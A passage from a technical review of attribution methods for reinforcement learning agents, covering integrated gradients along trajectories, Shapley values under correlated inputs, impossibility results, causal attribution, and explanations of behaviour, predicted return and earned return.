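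Their reasoning starts from a doubt about the straight line. For an image, nobody knows how the pixels "got" from the baseline to their actual values, so a straight line is as good a guess as any. In reinforcement learning the inputs really do change over time, and the record of the episode shows how. Yang and colleagues therefore integrate along the recorded trajectory. The baseline is the state at the end of the episode, where no more reward can follow and the return to be expected is 0. The method has four steps:

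1. Play an episode to the end and record all observations and actions.
2. Connect each pair of successive time steps by a short straight line, and compute integrated gradients along it. The published version uses five points per line.
3. For a given time step, add up the attributions over all the lines from there to the end of the episode.
4. Add up the scores of the features that belong to each agent, and use the sum as the training target for that agent's own Q-network.

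The sums for all agents add up to the critic's prediction for the team. Each short line accounts for the difference between the critic's predictions at its two ends, so adding the lines cancels the intermediate predictions and leaves $Q_{tot}$ at the current step minus $Q_{tot}$ at the end. The second term is zero by definition, though a trained critic may output a slightly different value.

They tested the method on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with twelve training runs per map. On three easier maps, it had median win rates of 94 to 95%, compared with 100% for QMIX, the strongest rival. On a harder map with eight units on each side, the method won 85% and QMIX won 16%. With one more unit on each side, the method won 92% and QMIX won 89%. When only the enemy had an extra unit, the method won 8% and every rival won 0%.

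These results show that the decomposition can be a useful training signal. Training became unstable with very few integration points, while five did about as well as 10 or 25, which suggests that the accuracy of the attributions affected learning. The ablations varied the design of the critic and the number of points, but none replaced the trajectory with a straight line to the same final state. The gain over QMIX could therefore come from the critic or from integrated gradients in general, rather than from integrating along the trajectory.

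A drawback of using the trajectory to explain a single prediction is that the attributions partly depend on what happened later, which had no influence on the prediction. If two episodes have the same observations and actions at some step and then diverge, the critic makes the same prediction in both at that step, but the attributions can differ because the paths to the end differ.

A trajectory can also double back, and Kavak and Wachinger point out that such a path can give credit to a feature that ends where it began. For example, a path for $f = x_1 x_2$ might run from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), then to (0, 1). The output is 0 at both ends and $x_1$ returns to 0, yet $x_1$ gets −1 and $x_2$ gets +1. The straight line between the same endpoints gives both 0. For dividing credit over an episode, one could defend these scores as a record of what each input contributed along the way,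 but they are misleading about which inputs matter to the network's current output compared with the baseline.

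## Input features that vary together

The inputs to an agent seldom vary independently. Physics links many of them. A lander with a leg on the ground has a height near zero, and its position at one step follows from its position and velocity at the step before. Other links come from design choices. A drone may carry two height sensors in case one fails, and Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together, with most pixels barely changing from one frame to the next. The rules of a game can also link objects, as in Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

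The policy also creates correlations between features because it determines which states the agent visits. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in a small maze. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, indicates which of two goals earns a reward. A trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, so its location then reveals the signal and the agent no longer needs to remember it. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one route to the other, agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal.

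The PPO agents' scores in the icy maze rose during training, then fell once the agents had settled on their routes. Deep Q-networks kept performing well because they learn from a store of experience that earlier policies collected. When the store held only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, their performance in the icy maze fell too. PPO is more prone to this decline because it learns only from the current policy's experience. Replacing 20% of its actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze but not in a second one. All of these environments are tiny, and the paper leaves open how strong the effect is in realistic tasks.

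*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its location and whether it holds the key. During training it always starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it approaches the door, and it can rely on location instead of checking for the key. In three such environments, agents that learned from advantages handled unfamiliar routes better than agents that learned from plain Q-values. PPO normally uses advantages too, yet it failed in the earlier experiments. Suau finds that batch size and the normalisation of advantages also affect what an agent learns, which may explain the difference.

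A policy that relies on the key and one that relies on the location would act identically in every recorded episode. People use attribution to distinguish such policies, and whether a method can do this depends on how it treats correlated inputs.

### Three networks that act alike

Suppose a craft has a barometer $b$ and an echo sounder $e$, which always give the same height reading, and a pitch sensor $p$, which varies independently. All three readings average 0. Three networks compute one number from them, such as the difference between two logits:

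$$A = b - p, \qquad B = e - p, \qquad C = 3b - 2e - p$$

Because $b$ equals $e$ throughout training, all three networks output $b - p$. At $b = e = 0.6$ and $p = 0.2$, each outputs 0.4.

The gradients are constant, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero scores each input as its weight times its reading. For network C, the barometer's score is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ and the echo sounder's is $-2 \times 0.6 = -1.2$.

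For Shapley values, interventional removal fills in the missing readings from background data, ignoring the readings that remain. If only $b$ remains in network C, the other two average out to 0 and the expected output is 1.8. Averaging over all orders gives the same scores as integrated gradients in this example. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for a linear model, $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the weight of input $i$ and $\mu_i$ is its average.

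Conditional removal averages over the values that are likely given the remaining readings. If $b$ is 0.6, then $e$ must be too, so the expected output of network C is $1.8 - 1.2 = 0.6$ whether $b$, $e$ or both remain. Whichever height sensor comes first in the order gets 0.6 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.3. Networks A and B give the same numbers.

| Network | Integrated gradients from zero, or Shapley with interventional removal ($b$, $e$, $p$) | Shapley with conditional removal ($b$, $e$, $p$) |
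|---|---|---|
| $A = b - p$ | 0.6, 0, −0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.2 |
| $B = e - p$ | 0, 0.6, −0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.2 |
| $C = 3b - 2e - p$ | 1.8, −1.2, −0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.2 |

The interventional scores describe the network, so an engineer could tell from them that network A would not react if the echo sounder failed and that network C would overreact to a fault in either height sensor. The conditional scores reflect the information in the data, and they split the credit between the two sensors because either one gives the height. Any network with the same outputs on the training data would get the same conditional scores, so they cannot show which sensor a network uses.

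Conditional removal can even give credit to an input that the network does not use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with two binary features and a model that simply outputs the first. If the second feature matches the first 90% of the time and both are 1, conditional removal gives the unused feature 0.2 of the total credit of 0.5. In health survey data, Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not include it, because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference.

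Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used interventional scores, as one would expect when the goal is to change the model's output. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores identified more of the 40, because the fitted model relied on some genes and not on others that carried similar information. Asking which features a policy uses is closer to the loan case, so interventional scores suit that question better. Papers that report SHAP values, the best-known Shapley scores for models, do not always make clear which kind they used. Chen and colleagues note that the original SHAP method aims at conditional removal but in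 practice approximates it by interventional removal.

### What training leaves open

Ordinary training can produce network C, even though it looks contrived. In a linear network with weights $w_b$ and $w_e$ on the two height sensors, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the reading it multiplies. The two readings are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount at every step. Training therefore brings their sum to 1 but leaves the difference $w_b - w_e$ unchanged. Weights that start at 2.5 and −2.5 end at 3 and −2, which is network C, while weights that start at 0.5 and −0.5 end at 1 and 0, which is network A.

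In general, when $b$ and $e$ move together, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial b} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial e}$$

Training constrains this sum, but attribution scores the two terms separately. Scores of +1.8 and −1.2 therefore describe network C accurately, but their large sizes and opposite signs come from its random starting weights, not from anything about flying. Choosing the path more carefully would not help. The straight line from zero already keeps $b$ equal to $e$ at every point, so it passes only through inputs that are possible for these sensors, but the partial derivatives still measure what would happen if one sensor moved without the other.

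Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the training data vary in only some directions of the input space, with $\ell$ of the $d$ directions unused. Training the first layer never changes the part of its weights that lies along the unused directions. As a result, the gradient in those directions has a length of at least

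$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, where $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active. If half the units are active and half the directions unused, the length is at least 0.35. The guarantee is strong for images, which have thousands of inputs: in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. For a lander with eight inputs and one unused direction, the theorem promises almost nothing, since the probability bound is only 6%. The simple argument about equal updates still applies there. Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce these leftover gradients.

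Opposite signs can also be useful. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider a sensor that measures a signal plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and a second sensor that measures only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$. The second sensor is useless alone, but $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Stacked frames offer a similar case. If $b$ and $e$ were an object's current and previous positions, the weights 3 and −2 would give

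$$3b - 2e = b + 2(b - e)$$

which is the position plus twice the latest movement, a sensible estimate of where the object will be in two steps. An unexpected sign in a trained critic could have either origin. Retraining from other starting weights can help to distinguish them, because a useful difference should tend to return while an accidental one should vary.

Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the target, so they count a nonzero score for a suppressor as a failure. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, among the methods that fail this way. The nonzero score is faithful to the network, which does subtract the second sensor, but it does not mean that the second sensor predicts the target.

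Because training doesn't determine which of several correlated features a network relies on, rankings of those features are also unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. For example, a faithful ranking puts the barometer first for network A and the echo sounder first for network B, so a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one network or leave the two sensors tied. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models brought reversals below 1%, but left equivalent features tied. Such an average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it cannot show which sensor a particular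 agent relies on.

### Impossible states

Interventional removal can pair a barometer reading of 0.6 with an echo sounder reading of −0.6. With $p$ at 0.2, network A then outputs 0.4, B outputs −0.8 and C outputs 2.8. No training example supports any of these outputs. Real networks are not linear, so their outputs for such inputs may be even less predictable. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the inputs that interventional removal generates for two correlated features, and some lie well outside the data the model would have been trained on. For a lander, such an input might combine a leg on the ground with a height of 1.

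Straight paths can cause the same problem. Observations from simulated robots often encode a joint angle as its cosine and sine. The straight path from 0 degrees, (1, 0), to 180 degrees, (−1, 0), runs through (0, 0), which is not the cosine and sine of any angle. The scores still include the gradients at such points.

Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but it needs a model of which values occur together. For an agent, that model depends on the states its policy visits, so the scores can change when the agent visits different states, even if the network's output for every input stays the same. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes keeping interventional removal but restricting it to the region where data lie. When the sensors always agree, this restriction forces $e$ to equal $b$, so each sensor again scores 0.3.

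Sometimes researchers can remove a feature and still leave a possible scene. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, studied networks that predict where a pedestrian or vehicle will go next. They removed a neighbouring pedestrian by cutting off the network's information about that person, as if the person had never been there. The neighbours contributed nothing to the accuracy of the predictions on three common datasets, although the networks' developers had partly credited their success to modelling interactions. The neighbours did contribute on basketball data, where players react to one another much more. This approach suits objects that can be absent, but a lander always has a height, so removing that feature requires a replacement value.

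### Duplicated features

Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, analyse copies that a function treats as interchangeable. Let $w_i$ run from 0, where feature $i$ has its baseline value, to 1, where it has its actual value. Their lemma concerns functions of the form

$$g(w_1, \dots, w_n) = h(\max\{w_1, \dots, w_t\}, w_{t+1}, \dots, w_n)$$

in which any one of the first $t$ features does the work of all of them. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero then gives the $t$ copies equal scores. Strictly speaking, the maximum has no unique gradient where the copies are equal, which is everywhere on this path, so the result assumes a gradient that treats the copies alike.

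Copies of a feature can push other features down the ranking, or can themselves rank below less important features. Suppose a method that satisfies completeness splits a total attribution of 0.9 equally among the copies, and another feature gets 0.2. Three copies get 0.3 each and take the top three places, so a reader who looks only at the top three misses the other feature. Five copies get 0.18 each and all rank below the other feature, even though the information they share matters much more.

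Their remedy, Greedy PIG, selects features in rounds. It runs integrated gradients, selects the highest-scoring features, sets them to their actual values in the baseline, and repeats. Once one copy is at its actual value, the maximum is already 1, so the other copies score 0 and later rounds can find different features. On 1,466 photographs, the features Greedy PIG selected preserved the classifier's prediction much better than those selected by ordinary integrated gradients, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.26. The test favours Greedy PIG because it measures nearly what the method selects for. Axiotis and colleagues point out that equal scores for all copies are preferable when the aim is to score every feature rather than find a small sufficient set.

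The lemma does not cover the two height sensors, because their readings are identical in the data but the networks treat them differently. Repeated selection would not change the scores for network C either. With the barometer already set to 0.6, the echo sounder would still get a score of −1.2.

Scoring the two sensors as a group works better here. Their integrated gradients scores add up to 0.6 in all three networks, and this sum is the combined effect that training constrains. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a proof that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. A group score is more stable, but it doesn't show which sensor the network uses, which matters if one breaks.

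### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A different limit applies even when features are independent. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution reveals how a model's output responds when one feature changes within a small interval around its actual value. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
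- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the small interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Take any two behaviours that someone might want to tell apart, such as an output that rises with height and one that falls. The theorem says that any test based only on the attribution satisfies

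$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports the first. Each is calculated for the model on which it is lowest. A test with a sensitivity of 80% therefore has a specificity of at most 20%, which is no better than flipping a biased coin that indicates the second behaviour 80% of the time.

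A positive attribution score does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the output is insensitive to the feature. Suppose a controller's only input is height, and its thrust is 0 at the baseline height of 0 and 0.5 at the actual height of 1. Completeness fixes the attribution at 0.5. In one network, thrust may be rising as height passes 1, while in another it may have reached 0.6 earlier and now be falling. A slight increase in height would then have opposite effects in the two networks, although the attribution is the same. Linearity extends the argument to models with several inputs because it allows one feature to be considered separately.

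The theorem is about worst-case models, which trained networks might not resemble, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at identifying whether a feature raises or lowers the output and at detecting whether the output responds to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the networks were agents. A lander's eight inputs are more like tabular data than images, which suggests but does not show that gradients may be informative about small changes to those inputs.

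The theorem still allows several ways to learn how a model responds to a feature. For a linear model, the attribution gives the response exactly, as it did for networks A, B and C. The gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. More knowledge about the model could also rule out the problematic cases. Another option is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model of limited steepness responds to 5% changes in ten features. That many runs is practical for most policy networks, although changing one of several correlated inputs again creates inputs that the agent never encountered.

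The attributions still satisfy completeness, and the theorem does not show that they are wrong. The error is in using them to answer a question about small changes. Later papers sometimes misstate the result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both.

### Adding a causal graph

Some recent methods try to resolve correlations by taking into account which features cause which. They require a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two features, where $X_1$ affects the output both directly and through $X_2$.

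Suppose an object moves by 0.6, from its previous position $X_1 = 0.2$ to its current position $X_2 = 0.8$. A network outputs $X_1 + X_2 = 1.0$, and all these quantities average 0. Interventional removal attributes 0.2 to the previous position and 0.8 to the current one. This describes the network correctly but ignores that the current position partly results from the previous one. Conditional removal attributes 0.1 and 0.9 if the previous position and the movement are normally distributed with equal variance. It credits the current position for the information it carries about the previous one, although a later position cannot cause an earlier one. A causal attribution that counts direct and indirect effects gives 0.4 to the previous position and 0.6 to the current one, which is credited only for the new movement.

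Asymmetric Shapley values consider only feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Shapley Flow gives credit to paths through the causal graph. Sun and colleagues' method, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to individual arrows, then combines it into feature scores. They argue that this lets a cause share credit for effects that arise only in combination with its consequences, while a consequence keeps the credit for its own independent variation.

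These methods depend on having the right causal graph and on estimating how the other features would respond if one of them changed. For a lander, the laws of motion determine many of the graph's arrows, but some correlations in an agent's recordings come from its policy. In Suau and colleagues' maze, the signal determines the first move, and therefore every later location, only after the agent has learned its routes. A graph for the trained agent would therefore be wrong for the same agent early in training.

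A correct graph also would not settle the case of the two height sensors. The true height causes both readings, and neither reading causes the other, so setting the barometer to a new value would not change the echo sounder reading. The causal scores for network C would again be 1.8 and −1.2. Makansi and colleagues summarise a related argument by Dominik Janzing and co-authors that dropping a feature is itself an intervention, so interventional removal is the causally correct choice. That argument is about changes to the numbers that enter a network, whereas the graph methods are about changes in the world that produces those numbers. Moving the craft, for example, would change both readings.

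## Attributing the action, the predicted return and the return earned

An attribution can divide the output of a policy or a critic among the network's inputs. The return an agent earns also depends on the environment, so neither network outputs it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) proposed a separate attribution for this return. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues extended the proposal into a framework that explains behaviour, predictions and outcomes, each with Shapley values over the features of one state.

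### What each Shapley value divides

For behaviour, the quantity is the probability of an action. If the agent knows only the features in a group $C$, the framework averages the policy over the visited states that match those features:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here $s_C$ is the set of known feature values, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following the policy is in state $s'$ given that it observes those values. Using this distribution makes the removal conditional. The Shapley values add up to the probability of the action in this state minus its average probability over all visited states. For continuous actions, the same holds with the mean command in place of the probability.

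For predictions, the framework averages the critic's output $\hat V(s')$ over the same matching states. The Shapley values add up to the critic's prediction for this state minus its average prediction.

Attributing the return earned requires the agent to act on the partial information. It draws its action from $\pi_C$ whenever it is in state $s$ and follows its normal policy in every other state. The expected return from $s$ under this modified policy is $v_C(s)$. The Shapley values add up to $v^\pi(s) - v_\emptyset(s)$, the expected return the agent gains by seeing the state instead of following its average policy there.

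Beechey and colleagues justify the averaging by proving that, of all policies limited to the features in $C$, $\pi_C$ is closest to the original in mean squared error. They reject training a new policy for each group of features because it might behave nothing like the original. They also reject using an "unknown" value, which the original agent never learned to interpret. Their framework allows interventional removal, but they prefer conditional removal because it avoids impossible states. But a feature can then get credit even if the policy never uses it, as with the two height sensors.

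### A junction where the three disagree

One of their examples is a vehicle that follows road signs. The only two features are the direction and the distance on each sign. At the first junction the sign shows "right, 10 miles" and the vehicle turns right. At the second it shows "left, 2 miles" and the vehicle turns left, which takes it to its destination. Each action costs 1 point and arrival earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally long route, but turning right at the second would take the vehicle off the map and end the episode.

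| Quantity divided | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 1 − 0.5, so +0.25 per feature | 1 − 0.5, so +0.25 per feature |
| Prediction: return expected by an accurate critic | 8 − 8.5, so −0.25 per feature | 9 − 8.5, so +0.25 per feature |
| Outcome: return earned | 8 − 8, so 0 per feature | 9 − 4, so +2.5 per feature |

The direction and the distance always receive equal credit because either one alone identifies the junction. At the first junction, they make a right turn more likely, lower the expected return, and have no effect on the return earned. All three attributions are correct, but the critic's negative scores are not reasons against turning right, and the behaviour scores do not show that the sign helps the vehicle do well there.

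The 4 in the last cell is the expected return of a vehicle that ignores the second sign and turns either way with equal probability, earning 9 or −1. The outcome attribution therefore depends on the penalty for a mistake that the trained vehicle never makes. If the vehicle lost another 20 points for leaving the map, each feature's outcome score would rise from 2.5 to 7.5, while the other two attributions would stay the same.

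Accurate information can also get a negative outcome score. In a small grid from the 2025 paper, the agent should go east from one starting square and north from every other square. In the other starting square, an agent that sees neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7. If it learns only its row, that probability falls to 2/3, because the same row contains the square where east is correct. The expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5, and the row coordinate gets a score of −0.17.

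### The objection to earlier uses

Beechey and colleagues called earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete". In most of them, researchers had applied the SHAP software to a policy or a value function, in tasks such as traffic signal control and drone flight.

The main objection concerns value functions. In a grid two squares wide where north is always the best move, the 2023 paper attributes the optimal Q-value of going north. That value is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the row above, so the vertical coordinate gets −0.5 in the bottom row. Yet seeing this coordinate changes neither the agent's action nor the return it earns. The attribution correctly explains the predicted return, but it would be a mistake to read it as explaining the action or the return earned. It also helps to attribute the difference between the Q-values of north and east instead.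 North's Q-value is 1 higher in every square, so both coordinates get zero.

Another objection applies to policies that output a single discrete action. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If a policy fires the left engine in half of the matching states and the right engine in the other half, the average action number is 2, the main engine, which the policy never fires in those states. Averaging action probabilities avoids this problem. Beechey and colleagues note that an earlier study of traffic signals attributed probabilities but did not specify which states it averaged over.

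Most analyses of policies are incomplete rather than incorrect. They can explain which features made an action likely, but not whether those features helped the agent earn a higher return. Using SHAP's interventional removal does not by itself make a study incorrect, since it suits questions about input dependence.

### Reward shaping separates the critic from the actor

A critic's attributions can change completely while the best behaviour stays the same. One way to show this is potential-based reward shaping, in which a designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and adds its discounted change to every reward:

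$$R'_{t+1} = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential is 0 at the end of an episode. In the discounted sum of these rewards, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first remains:

$$G'_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R'_{t+k+1} = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

Taking expectations gives $V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$ and $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The shift is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions and the optimal policy do not change. By linearity, however, the critic's attributions become

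$$\phi_i(V') = \phi_i(V) - \phi_i(\Phi)$$

and the designer can choose $\Phi$ freely.

Suppose the potential at each of the vehicle's junctions is twice the junction's value, so 16 at the first and 18 at the second. The shaped returns are then −8 and −9, which average −8.5. Each feature's prediction score changes from −0.25 to +0.25 at the first junction and from +0.25 to −0.25 at the second. The vehicle should still make the same turns. If the potential instead equals the value function, an accurate critic predicts 0 everywhere and every feature scores zero.

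Shaping can speed up or slow down learning, so two agents that train for a limited time may end up with different policies. The argument doesn't depend on this, because one could freeze a trained actor and train two new critics to predict its return, one with the original rewards and one with the shaped rewards. Accurate critics would have different attributions even though the actor is the same. This proves that a critic's attributions need not describe the actor, though it doesn't show how often they fail to in ordinary training.

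Outcome attributions pass this test. The returns being compared all start from the same state $s$, so shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from each and leaves their differences unchanged. At the second junction, the shaped return is −9 with the sign and −14 without it, so each feature again gets +2.5.

### Measuring the return earned

In an actor-critic agent, the actor's attributions divide a probability or a command among the input features, and the critic's divide a prediction that may be wrong. Neither output is a reward. Suppose the vehicle's critic wrongly predicted 10 at the first junction and 6 at the second. Its average prediction would be 8, and each feature at the first junction would get +1. These scores would suggest that the first sign indicates a higher return, although the vehicle earns less from the first junction than from the second.

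Attributing the return earned requires running the environment:

1. Put the simulator in the state $s$ and choose a group of known features.
2. Draw a visited state that matches those features, and take the action that the policy would take there.
3. Play on to the end with the normal policy, repeating step 2 if the agent comes back to $s$, and record the return.
4. Average over many episodes, repeat for every group of features, and put the averages into the Shapley formula.

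Explaining one state of the lander would take 25,600 simulated flights, at 100 episodes for each of the 256 groups of features. The result explains the expected return from that state. The return of a single flight also depends on chance, for example in which actions the policy samples.

Hiding features in a single state is a sensible test for a vehicle that makes two decisions. A lander may make hundreds and almost never returns to exactly the same state, so this procedure would hide a feature for only one time step. Later actions could correct most mistakes, and the scores would often be close to zero even for features the flight depends on. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides features in every state. In the small grid with the two starting squares, the horizontal coordinate contributed 1.43 points of return and the vertical coordinate 0.64. In larger tasks, an agent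 missing features throughout an episode may reach states that the original policy never visited, leaving no matching states to average over.

The different attributions can also help test an explanation. In a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares, two unopened squares with mines under them got negative outcome scores. Beechey and colleagues guessed that seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They checked the behaviour attributions and found that they were positive for opening those squares, which the outcome scores alone could not have shown.

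### Reconstructing the action

A behaviour attribution explains one action at a time, and people still have to work out from it what the agent will do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this human inference with a fixed rule. For each object on the screen, such as a food pellet in Pac-Man, they compute an attribution score for every possible action and assign the object to the action with the highest score. The reconstructed action is the one assigned to the most objects within a certain distance of the agent. A second version counts all objects but gives nearby ones more weight. "Agreement" is the share of game frames in which the reconstructed action matches the agent's preferred action.

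They tested five attribution methods on thousands of frames per game. In one version of Pac-Man, the network received grids that marked the position of each kind of object, while the other games used images. Occlusion replaces one object at a time with zeros and records the change in output. SARFA, another perturbation method, looks for changes that affect the chosen action more than the others. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. With a vote among nearby objects, the detailed results were as follows:

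| Method | Pac-Man, grids | Pac-Man, images | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| SARFA | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Gradient | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Occlusion came first in three of the four games, but its lead was large only on the grids. Integrated gradients did little better on the grids than random guessing among four actions, which would score about 0.25. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the baseline of zeros, which in this game means a grid with no food, no ghosts and no Pac-Man. They also report higher agreement for attributions of the softmax outputs than of the raw outputs, possibly in part because softmax removes any amount that all the raw outputs share.

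Agreement is a stricter test than judging whether a map looks sensible, but it measures the attribution and the voting rule together. An accurate attribution could score badly because the vote does not account for combinations of objects, such as a pellet with a ghost behind it. A high score could also come partly from the layout of the game. A rule that always moved Pac-Man towards the nearest pellet might match many of the agent's actions without any attribution, so its score would be a useful baseline.

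They also applied the method to four Pac-Man agents from different stages of training, which won between 0% and 90% of their games. The agent that never won already had high agreement for votes by ghosts, but not for votes by food. They interpret this to mean that agents learn to survive before they learn to win.

### Approximations for more features

Exact Shapley values soon become too expensive, because each additional feature doubles the number of groups. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate them. For behaviour, their method, FastSVERL, uses two:

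- One network predicts the policy's action probabilities from states in which a placeholder value hides randomly chosen features. Different states can look identical once some features are hidden, and the error is lowest when the network predicts their average, which is $\pi_C$.
- The other network outputs one score per feature. Training pushes the scores of each group $C$ to add up to $\pi_C - \pi_\emptyset$, with groups weighted so that the best solution is the Shapley values.

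Once trained, the scoring network can explain any state in a single pass. Attributing outcomes requires another network, which predicts the return for each combination of a state and a group of known features.

A version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states was small enough for the estimates to be compared with exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the outcome attributions and for both networks they depend on. That bound allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would matter for scores as small as the vehicle's 0.25. Errors also accumulated from one network to the next. Drawing a single matching state at random instead of training the averaging network removed one source of error and halved the total training time for behaviour attributions.

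They then trained the behaviour networks on versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest has at least 280 billion states, but the number of training steps hardly grew. Nobody can compute the exact values at this size, so the results show that training converges but not that the scores are right. A low error for the scoring network means only that it matches the averaging network, which may itself be wrong. In one example, the scores credited the three guesses that narrowed down the code and gave almost nothing to empty rows. This is encouraging, but it is only evidence that the scores are plausible.

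All of these games have discrete states. Beechey and Şimşek identify continuous states as a major difficulty, because recorded experience covers them only sparsely. A lander's exact height and speed seldom recur, so there may be no recorded states that match a given group of feature values.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) reduce the number of features instead. Their system compresses four 84-by-84 game frames, or 28,224 numbers, into 16 features and computes SHAP scores for them. It then trains a simpler model (a decision tree, logistic regression or linear regression) to imitate the agent's actions. They tested agents trained with PPO, A2C and a deep Q-network on two Atari games and Lunar Lander.

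| Return as a share of the PPO agent's return | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

The linear regression predicts an action number and rounds it, so it has the same flaw as averaging action numbers. In Lunar Lander, its errors accumulated until the craft crashed. The A2C agents in both Atari games repeated a single action throughout, which any model can imitate, so those cases provide no evidence about the method.

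The trees and logistic regressions show that simple models can often replace these agents, but not that the SHAP scores are faithful. ReShap never uses the scores to train the simple models, so these models would have earned the same returns even if every score had been wrong. In the Atari games, the 16 features also have no known meaning, so a high score for feature 13 does not reveal which part of the screen mattered. Qian and colleagues tested the full trees but cut the printed versions to three levels, so the trees in the paper are easier to read than the ones that earned these returns.

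The Lunar Lander scores are easier to interpret. Vertical velocity had the largest mean absolute score for all three agents. Height came second for PPO and the deep Q-network, and horizontal position came second for A2C. Taking absolute values matters for such a ranking because, as Beechey and colleagues proved, each feature's signed behaviour scores with conditional removal average exactly zero over the states that the policy visits.

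In ReShap's results for the deep Q-network in Lunar Lander, the decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. The logistic regression matched 73% of the actions and earned 198.4% of the agent's return. A model can thus copy an agent's actions more closely than another model does and still perform much worse, depending on which actions it gets wrong.

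## Control tests: randomised networks and planted answers

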